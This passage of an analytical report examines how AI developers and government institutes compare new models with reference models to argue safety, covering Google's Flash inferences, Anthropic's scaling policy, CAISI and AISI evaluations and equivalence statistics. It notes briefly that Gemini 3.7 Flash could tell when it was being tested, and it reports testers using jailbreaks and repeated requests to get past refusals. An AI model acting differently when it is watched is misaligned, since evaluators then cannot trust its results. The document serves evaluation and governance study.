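| Operating a computer by typed commands (Terminal-bench 2.1) | 73.8% | 78.0% | 54.0% |
| Programming tasks (SWE-Bench Pro) | 54.2% | 58.7% | 54.2% |
| Machine-learning engineering (MLE-Bench) | 42.6% | 63.9% | 39.2% |
| Office and professional work (GDPVal-AA v2, rating) | 965 | 1421 | 1140 |
| Price per million tokens of output | $12.00 | $7.50 | $2.50 |

The argument is reasonable for Flash-Lite, which scores at or below the reference on most of these tests but higher on office work. But a user gets nearly five times as much output from Flash-Lite for the same money, which matters where attackers can profit from repeated attempts.

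The argument is much weaker for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which beats the reference model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on every benchmark in its own model card. On DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, it scores 49 per cent against 12 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google nevertheless justified the choice of reference by calling Gemini 3.1 Pro the "most generally capable model" at the time. The 21-point gain in machine-learning engineering is especially hard to reconcile with Google's claim of no material increase in several domains, including machine-learning research.

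Google could reply that MLE-Bench is not one of its risk tests, and that a model can improve a great deal at engineering while remaining far from automating research. That may well be true, but it is an argument about the model's distance from the threshold, so Google would have to show how far below the threshold Gemini 3.1 Pro was. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, complained that Google had published only a quick summary of that model's safety tests. Under the EU's test for similarly safe models, an MLE-Bench gap this large would probably disqualify 3.6 Flash for any risk to which the benchmark was relevant.

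### What a direct test added

In August Google returned to testing a Flash model directly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives a finding for each domain under the company's new *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1*. This version introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are meant to catch significant risks that may appear at lower levels of ability. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached neither a tracked nor a critical level.

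The result gives some support to the earlier inferences. Google built 3.7 Flash as an improved version of 3.6 Flash, so if the later model was below the critical levels, the earlier one probably was too. But Google had already released 3.6 Flash before it had this result, and the support depends on the August tests being sound.

The direct tests also produced information that could not have been inferred. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks and for one of the levels for weapons of mass destruction. In the weapons tests, some experts obtained accurate and usable information for both scenarios, though average scores were modest and the model needed expert guidance on certain details. The model was also better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at recognising its own situation, and could correctly tell when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave differently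 in it, which could make the other results less reliable. Google found that the model could not get round the test environment's restrictions.

A month later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) returned to inference, with 3.7 Flash as the reference. 3.7 Flash was a better choice than Gemini 3.1 Pro because it was recent and Google had published findings for each domain. Google compared each of 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash with a model it had tested directly, so an error in one inference did not carry over into the next.

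However, Google relied less on the alert thresholds than before. It had run additional cybersecurity tests on 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash because earlier models had reached the alert threshold in that domain. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached alert thresholds in two domains, yet Google reports no additional tests of 3.8 Flash in either. A small increase matters most when the reference model is already close to a critical level, so inferences in these two domains need the most support.

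3.8 Flash was also known to differ from 3.7 Flash outside the capability tests. It did 5.4 percentage points worse on an automated check of content safety in several languages. Google's reviewers found that the failures in such checks were overwhelmingly false alarms or not serious. That finding may be enough for everyday content, but it does not show whether the refusals that protect against severe misuse have also become weaker in some languages.

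### Anthropic's "notably more capable" rule

Google ran at least some assessments before inferring that a Flash model was below the thresholds. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to have a rule that a comparison could make further testing unnecessary. The rule was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff first assessed whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have undergone a comprehensive assessment. If it was not, the policy required no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could still order it. For a comprehensive assessment, staff had to map the likely routes to harm, test versions of the model without safety training, allow for the resources of realistic attackers, and forecast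 how much scores might rise before the next round.

Anthropic counted a model as notably more capable than its comparator if "Effective Compute" had increased at least fourfold or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. A fourfold increase meant that the model had improved on the relevant tasks as much as if Anthropic had trained the comparator with four times the computation. Anthropic described how to measure this as an open research question, and it counted the fine-tuning and elicitation improvements in calendar time because it had no better measure.

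The rule sensibly compared each new model with the last one that had received a comprehensive assessment, so Anthropic could not avoid testing by advancing in small steps. Suppose it had fully assessed model R and then built a model with three times R's Effective Compute. That model could skip the comprehensive assessment. If the next model tripled Effective Compute again, it would have nine times as much as R and would need the full assessment.

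Whether skipping was safe depended on how much room R had left. Let d be the distance between R's measured ability and the threshold, and let g be the most that ability could grow before the rule required a new assessment. Since R may also have had ability that the tests failed to bring out, e(R), a skipped model was sure to be below the threshold only if

d > e(R) + g

Anthropic knew none of these quantities precisely. The first version of its policy, from 2023, required tests every three months and a sixfold compute buffer between a tested model and the threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company lengthened the interval in 2024 because frequent testing had left too little time for thorough testing. It also dropped the fixed buffer, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large it should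 be. After that, the policy specified how far a model could advance without a full assessment, but not how far below the threshold the last tested model had to be.

Elicitation had also fallen short. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its history of the policy that some of its evaluations under the first version lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best. It considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. But a member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that there had been significant under-elicitation (e(R) was large), though the models were so far from the thresholds (d was larger) that better elicitation was unlikely to have taken them across.

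That defence weakens as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required subjective assessments. A company needs to know how far a model is from the threshold to decide whether a somewhat better model may skip the tests.

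Anthropic has also used comparison to increase scrutiny rather than reduce it. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by each later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5 in capability, and it published one for Opus 4.6. This use of comparison requires much weaker premises, because it is easier to establish that a new model is more capable than an old one than to establish that it is still below a threshold. If the comparison wrongly suggests a large improvement, the only consequence is an unnecessary report.

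### What version 3 does instead

Later that month, Anthropic replaced the whole structure with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which dropped the preliminary assessment that could excuse a model from a comprehensive one. The policy's central document is the Risk Report, in which the company describes its models' abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model the company currently offers to the public and certain models it uses only internally. Anthropic therefore analyzes these models even if they are hardly better than their predecessors.

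Comparison still affects when Anthropic must publish a risk analysis. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of concluding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Anthropic can cover other models in its next regular report, which may be about half a year away. Under version 2.2, the comparison determined whether a model needed a comprehensive assessment at all.

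The new trigger is also vaguer. Version 2.2 set a number, though its measurement was uncertain, while version 3.4 lets Anthropic decide what counts as significantly more capable. This gives the company more freedom in applying the comparison, but less depends on the result.

Anthropic's new policy also allows arguments from sibling models. The company expects to analyse similar models together to avoid repetition, provided it justifies each grouping. The policy does not define similarity or require particular tests of it. Outside reviewers may examine the reasoning, but the policy requires a full external review only in limited cases, such as a heavily redacted report on models that have crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research.

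## Choosing comparators and measuring whether two models are equivalent

Two government bodies have published much more detailed comparisons than Google or Anthropic. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test open-weight models from China against closed models from American companies to measure how far the open models trail. They aren't deciding whether to clear the models for release, but they face the same choices as a developer who wants to claim that M is no more capable than R.

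Those choices can change the answer a great deal. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model equal to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber ability. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on simulated attacks against whole networks. The two institutes measured different things, so their results do not contradict each other. But someone could cite a government test to support calling GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.5.

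### Which models to compare

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, reported in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get round refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. NIST calls the American models "reference models", but they are only comparators, because CAISI did not need to show that their risk was acceptable.

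Comparing only the best models is a sensible way to find out who leads, but it does not explain the gap. Hartford, who makes models without refusals, objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that CAISI had left out early American models and other open models, such as Llama and Mistral. Hartford argued that including them would have shown that open models in general have fewer protections than closed ones. Hartford also criticised CAISI's private benchmarks because outsiders cannot reproduce the results.

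The first objection is only partly right, since one of the American models, gpt-oss, is open-weight. However, NIST's announcement gives a single jailbreak figure for the American models, so readers cannot tell whether gpt-oss behaved more like DeepSeek's models or the closed ones. The choice of comparators also deserves scrutiny because NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which had an interest in the result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as evidence that "American AI dominates". This interest does not make the scores wrong, but it is a good reason to set the rule for choosing comparators before testing.

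CAISI does not appear to have replied publicly to Hartford, but its later work meets part of the objection. In July 2026, it compared GLM-5.2's safeguards with those of other open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, and those of closed American models.

The results for an earlier Kimi model show how much depends on the choice of comparator. In December 2025, CAISI published scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, alongside scores for three American models it had used in September.

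| Test (per cent solved) | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known software flaws (CVE-Bench) | 50.5 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 |
| Hacking exercises (Cybench) | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 |
| Programming (SWE-Bench Verified) | 56.2 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 83.8 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 |
| School mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 84.3 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 |

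Kimi K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5 on all of these tests and on seven of CAISI's eight tests overall. It was worse than Opus 4 at hacking and programming but better at science and mathematics. It beat gpt-oss on everything except Cybench. A developer who chose the comparator after seeing these scores could pick GPT-5 and report that the new model added almost nothing.

CAISI described GPT-5 and Opus 4 as older models. Comparing against older models is a cautious way to show that a model is behind the frontier, since the newest models are presumably further ahead, but it is the wrong way to show that a model has caught up.

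In May 2026 CAISI published an explicit rule for choosing which American models to compare with DeepSeek V4 Pro on cost. It excluded models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (a short piece of text), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more. The rule makes the finding in DeepSeek's favour more convincing because it selects the strongest American competitor on price.

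### Which tasks to count

The same evaluation led to a dispute about which tasks to use for comparison. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro's overall ability was about eight months behind the frontier and close to GPT-5's. But on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months older than it.

CAISI combined the results with a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. The method gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is

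p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A computer then calculates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the answers. CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999. Opus 4.6 would therefore have about a 76 per cent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

This gap is an average of very uneven results. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on one science test and all three mathematics tests, and trailed it by one point on another science test and by five on SWE-Bench Verified. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on the other three tests, which covered hacking exercises (CTF-Archive-Diamond), translating programs into other languages (PortBench) and abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2).

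Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, pointed out that these three benchmarks explain the large difference in ability scores. They also noted that CAISI ran only part of the hacking benchmark on V4 Pro and extrapolated the rest, that PortBench is private, and that CAISI scored the puzzles differently from the public leaderboard. CAISI's weighting probably increased the effect. It gave equal weight to five subject areas and to each benchmark within an area. If it applied those weights to the nine benchmarks in its table, the three on which V4 Pro did worst carried half the total weight, because hacking and puzzles were each the only benchmark in their area.

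CAISI says it committed to its overall benchmark suite in advance and did not select benchmarks by their results. If so, it didn't pick tests because V4 Pro would lose on them, but its weighting of the tests could still be wrong. No weighting of puzzles against mathematics is correct for every purpose. If the claim concerns a particular danger, such as cyberattacks, the evaluator can leave out irrelevant tests, as CAISI did two months later when it estimated GLM-5.2's cyber ability separately.

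The statistical method also has limits. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, observe that its standard tools come from human testing, whereas AI benchmarks usually involve fewer test-takers, far more questions, and abilities that may fall into clusters. CAISI used 35 models, which is few by the standards of human exams. A single ability score also cannot show that a model is excellent at mathematics but mediocre at hacking, which is a serious drawback when only the hacking is dangerous.

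### Versions, refusals and tools

A model's score depends on the copy the evaluator runs. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. It used FP8, a compressed form that stores the parameters less precisely, because Z.ai seemed to serve that form to its users. CAISI first reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two benchmarks to rule out mistakes in the setup. It warned that tests through Z.ai's online service might give different results, especially for safeguards.

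Refusals affect the comparison even more. For its capability tests, CAISI used special versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the external filters that block dangerous requests, but it left every model's trained refusals in place. GLM-5.2 was clearly less capable than Opus 4.8 on an exploit-writing benchmark, scoring 21 per cent to Opus 4.8's 38 per cent. But when CAISI tested the publicly available versions, with their filters, on ten tasks of this kind, GLM-5.2 never refused. A weaker model that never refuses may help an attacker more than a stronger one that refuses. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether to compare what the models can do or what users can get from them.

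Which version of each model to compare depends on the claim. To show that M is below a capability threshold, the evaluator should remove the refusals from both models, because trained refusals can hide ability. To estimate marginal risk, the evaluator should compare M in the form attackers would use with R in the form they can already get. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, and got past this by repeating the request a few times. Counting those refusals as failures would have understated the model's ability.

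Tools and prompts can be just as important. For mathematics, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. Without these instructions, scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on the OTIS-AIME test, and a drop of that size would have put it at roughly 89 to 94 per cent, near GPT-5.4 mini's 90 per cent in the May evaluation.

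Evaluators disagree about what equal treatment means. CAISI gives every model the same simple tool-use software (a "harness") and the same token budget, which makes the test easy to repeat and prevents testers from working harder on a favoured model. But Brand and Lambert argue that companies train models for particular harnesses, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, so a fair comparison would give each model the harness it was trained for and its own prompts. Eliciting better performance from both models would not necessarily narrow the gap between them. Brand believes that the open models are closer to the closed ones in practice, while Lambert thinks the closed models have a larger lead.

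For a safety claim, treating both models identically matters less than making sure that testing doesn't underestimate M's ability more than R's. A standard setup that suits R better will underestimate M more, even though both models receive the same instructions. The safest approach is to give M its best available harness and prompts, and to accept that R may look a little weaker than it is.

AISI acknowledges that it did no specific elicitation for the open-weight models and probably underestimated them slightly. The true lag may therefore be shorter, leaving defenders less time before attackers have today's best capabilities. To check whether its token limit mattered, AISI also tested with twenty times as many tokens per task and a larger set of tasks, and it matched the open models to the same closed ones. But the same number of tokens can cost far less with one model than with another.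 One long attempt at a network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could buy about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus.

Because all these settings affect scores, a developer should not take R's score from someone else's report. CAISI says that its SWE-Bench Verified results tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, harness and token budgets. A model's published score on the same benchmark can also change within a few weeks. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent on the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitBench. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published later in July, gives 24 per cent and does not explain the change.

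### What a lag in months measures

Both institutes convert scores into time by finding the closed model that an open model matches and counting the months between their release dates. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that usually need ten years' experience in security. It also used "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours.

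AISI concluded from these tests that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, less than the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models in 2025. The range fits GLM-5.2 well, but it fits V4 Pro only on the short tasks. On the network attack, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has made similar estimates with an index that combines many benchmarks.

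| Source | Models and tasks | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | about 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, network attacks | just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models against best closed models since January 2026, overall | 4 months on average |
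| Epoch AI | Chinese models against American models since 2023, overall | 7 months on average |

Some of the disagreement arises because "open against closed" and "Chinese against American" are different comparisons. Months are also an awkward unit for risk, because a four-month lag can mean a large difference in ability if closed models improve quickly. Epoch AI describes the average gap underlying its four-month figure as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A company could truthfully call its model "only four months behind" to attract customers and "a generation behind" to reassure a regulator. Anyone making a safety argument should therefore report the difference in ability on the dangerous tasks, and use months only for questions about time, such as how long defenders have to prepare.

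### Why "no significant difference" does not show equivalence

Even with a good comparator and a fair test, chance affects the scores. Evaluators often call two models comparable because they found no statistically significant difference. But they may have missed a real difference because they asked too few questions.

Suppose models M and R each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance error, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points, for each score. For the difference between two independent scores, it is √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, or about 14 points. M could therefore easily be 10 points better than R despite their identical scores. A developer can make a finding of no significant difference more likely by using a short test.

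Kimi K3's results on "The Last Ones" show why the lack of a significant difference does not establish that two models are equivalent. According to UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while one of the leading closed models did so in six of ten. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual limit of 0.05, so the difference is not statistically significant. The institutes also counted the steps completed, on which Kimi K3 averaged 17 and the leading models 28.5, and concluded that Kimi K3 was far behind.

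In its cost comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, CAISI removed only models that were "significantly" worse. It then described the two models' ability scores, 800 ± 28 and 749 ± 46, as similar. If the two errors are independent, the difference is 51 ± 54 points, so V4 Pro might be no better than GPT-5.4 mini, or it might have almost twice the odds of solving a given task. This uncertainty hardly matters for a price comparison, but it would matter a great deal if GPT-5.4 mini were the reference model in a safety argument.

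### How many questions an equivalence test needs

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first chooses a margin δ and assumes that M is stronger than R by at least that much. Only strong evidence against this assumption allows M to pass. If D is M's score minus R's and SE is its standard error, M passes when

D + 1.645 × SE < δ

With this rule, a model that is really δ points stronger passes at most 5 per cent of the time. A short test now makes it harder for the developer's model to pass, because the standard error is larger.

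Suppose both models have a true score of 50 per cent, the margin is 5 points, and the evaluator wants an equally capable model to pass 80 per cent of the time. The number of questions for each model is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,240

The figure 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent limit on wrong passes, and 0.842 comes from the 80 per cent target. Each 0.25 is the variance of a single answer, 0.5 × 0.5. This sample size is enough to show only that M is at most 5 points stronger, which is sufficient for a safety claim because a weaker M is not a safety concern. To show that the models are within 5 points of each other in either direction, the evaluator needs about 1,710 questions. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed in both cases.

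Most benchmarks are far smaller. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, OTIS-AIME has 30 questions, ExploitBench 41, CTF-Archive 285 and SWE-Bench Verified 489. AISI has 70 short hacking tasks, only eight of them at expert level. It found GLM-5.2 comparable to the best closed models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty, but the eight expert tasks can reveal only a very large difference.

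Evaluators can reduce the number by giving both models the same questions, as they normally do, and analysing the answers in pairs. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, then add nothing to the difference. If the models are equally capable and d is the share of questions on which only one of them is right, the formula becomes

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / δ²

Two unrelated models that each score 50 per cent disagree on half the questions, so the evaluator again needs 1,240 questions. If two models disagree on only 20 per cent, about 500 are enough, and SWE-Bench Verified would be almost large enough. To use this method, the evaluator needs both models' results for each question, not just the two totals.

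The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and many are not. SWE-Bench Verified takes its 489 problems from 12 software projects, and all 41 tasks in ExploitBench concern the same part of the Chrome browser. A model that knows one of these programs well will do well on many questions, so the effective number of questions is smaller than the number asked. Repeating each question, as AISI does, reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts but does not add new questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends statistical models that separate the sources of variation and estimate how difficult each question is.

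The significance of a 5-point margin also depends on where it falls on the scale. A rise from 50 to 55 per cent increases the odds of success by about a fifth, while a rise from 90 to 95 per cent more than doubles them and halves the number of failures. The evaluator has to base the margin on what is known about the danger, such as how much a model's success rate would have to rise to let a novice finish a task that most novices now fail.

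### A rule that no score may be higher

The EU's code of practice requires a model to score no higher than its reference model on every relevant light-weight benchmark, apart from small allowances. Without any allowance, the rule would reject most models that are exactly as capable as the reference. Such a model has an even chance of scoring higher on any one benchmark. With five benchmarks whose chance errors are independent, it passes all of them with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. If the errors are perfectly correlated, so that a lucky result on one benchmark means a lucky result on all, it passes half the time. For real benchmarks, the probability is somewhere between these two figures.

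Kimi K2 Thinking scored lower than GPT-5 on seven of eight tests but higher on the last, a set of 58 mathematics problems, with 93.1 per cent against 91.8. That lead amounts to less than one problem, yet the model would have failed a strict rule that it score no higher than GPT-5 on any test.

A margin reduces such mistakes but also allows stronger models to pass. The next table gives M's chance of passing all five of a set of independent benchmarks with 100 questions each. It assumes that both models score around 50 per cent and that M passes a benchmark whenever its measured lead is within the margin.

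| M's true lead over R on every benchmark | No margin | 5-point margin | 14-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 25% | 89% |
| 5 points | 0.1% | 3% | 59% |
| 10 points | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 19% |

A 14-point margin rarely fails equally capable models, but it also passes more than half of those that are 5 points stronger. If the errors are perfectly correlated, a model 10 points stronger passes 71 per cent of the time. No margin solves this problem on 100-question tests, because chance errors are larger than the differences the rule has to detect. With 1,240 questions per benchmark, and again assuming independent errors, a 5-point margin would pass 97 per cent of equally capable models and only 3 per cent of those that are 5 points stronger.

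Requiring a formal equivalence test on each benchmark is stricter still. If an equally capable model has an 80 per cent chance of passing each test, it has only a 33 per cent chance of passing all five of a set of independent tests. To raise that chance to 80 per cent, the evaluator would need about 2,250 questions per benchmark, though pairing the two models' answers could reduce this number.

The strict rule works much better for clearly weaker models. If M's true score is 20 points below R's on every benchmark, M passes five 100-question tests about 99 per cent of the time, even without a margin.

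### What a report has to disclose

To check a choice of comparators, a reader needs to know:

- which models the evaluator considered, how it chose among them, and whether it fixed the rule before seeing any scores;
- the exact version of each model, its release date, who hosted it, and any compression;
- which filters and trained refusals were active, and how the evaluator counted refused tasks;
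- the prompts, tools, number of attempts, token limits and costs for each model, with any extra effort spent on one of them;
- every benchmark the evaluator ran, including any it left out of the final comparison, with the number of questions and the weight of each;
- the results for each question, or at least the share on which the models disagreed, and a confidence interval for the difference between them;
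- the equivalence margin, the reason for its size, and the date on which the evaluator set it.

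## Rivals' models as the baseline, and how small allowances add up

When a developer compares its model with those its rivals have already released, it claims only that its model adds little to the risk people already face. The least careful company can then set the baseline for everyone else.

### The case for counting marginal risk

Marginal risk became a central idea in the debate over open-weight models, which critics feared would help terrorists and criminals. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) replied that the critical question was how much risk these models added beyond that of closed models or older technology. They considered the evidence of added risk quite limited. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, February 2024) set out a method for measuring marginal risk.

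Biology is the clearest example of their reasoning. Withholding an open model with accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic might deny an attacker very little, because the internet already contains such information. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies which found that language models did not significantly improve access to this information compared with the internet alone. They also suggest that information may not be the main obstacle to an attack, in which case controls at later stages would protect people better.

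Under Kapoor and colleagues' method, an evaluator first names the likely attackers and their resources, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The evaluator looks for evidence that open models add to the risk only after completing these steps. The evaluator also considers how easily new defences could handle the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete.

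They also applied the method to two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users can fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, the models run on an ordinary laptop, and people without technical skill can use them.

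The first result depends on assumptions that evaluators need to keep checking. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools, and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. They also make clear that an incomplete study may still be right about the danger, even though it fails to demonstrate an increase in risk. Their finding that there is no good evidence of marginal risk therefore does not mean that marginal risk is low.

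This early work mostly used closed models as the baseline for open ones. Companies with closed models have since begun to use open models as their baseline. If regulators accept both arguments, one developer can release an open model because closed models are equally capable, and another can weaken a closed model's safeguards because the open model has none, without either having to show that its model is safe.

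### What company policies say about rivals

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company and policy | How other developers' models count |
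|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer's dangerous system lacks comparable ones, subject to conditions |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | It may adjust security levels if a model's abilities do not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security |
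| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | A model is critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | It considers how much a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework (February 2025) | It considers how much a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

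Read literally, Meta's test has the odd consequence that if two companies release equally capable models, neither is critical, because an attacker could cause the catastrophe with either. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

Anthropic broadened its clause. Its first policy, from 2023, allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, Anthropic required only that another developer's conduct pose a serious risk to the world. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind moved slightly the other way. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar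 ones, and in September it removed that line.

The wording in the table predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework. OpenAI's clause has lasted longer. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds. OpenAI was still applying those thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, Astra, had reached the highest level for cyberattacks.

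### OpenAI's conditions

When OpenAI introduced the clause, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover that case, but the company attached conditions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own safeguards for that kind of risk only if:

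- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Rigorous confirmation is important because uncertainty about a rival's model would otherwise help OpenAI justify weaker safeguards. When OpenAI could not rule out that its own models had crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated them as if they had, which led to stronger safeguards. Making the same assumption about a rival's model would have the opposite effect.

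The third condition stops OpenAI from having the weakest safeguards, but lets it come close. If safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100 and the rival's scored 20, OpenAI's could drop from 90 to 25 and still meet this condition. The first condition might prevent such a drop, but OpenAI does not specify how large an increase in risk would be meaningful. None of the three conditions requires OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival strengthens its own or withdraws its model.

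Rivals' models also affect how OpenAI decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, makes this decision and considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", using any public evidence about other developers' safeguards. The framework does not attach the three conditions to this step. OpenAI may intend them to apply, but the group could count a rival's lax safeguards in M's favour without formally lowering any requirement.

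OpenAI still uses fixed baselines for some of its thresholds. In biology, it compares a model's help to novices with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. In AI research, it compares the model with OpenAI's own researchers in 2024. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how it complies with Californian and EU law, keeps the 2021 comparison. OpenAI (2026) describes the older framework as still the foundation of its approach. Because the 2021 baseline is fixed, a rival's release cannot move OpenAI's model out of the High category in biology, though it can affect which safeguards the company requires there.

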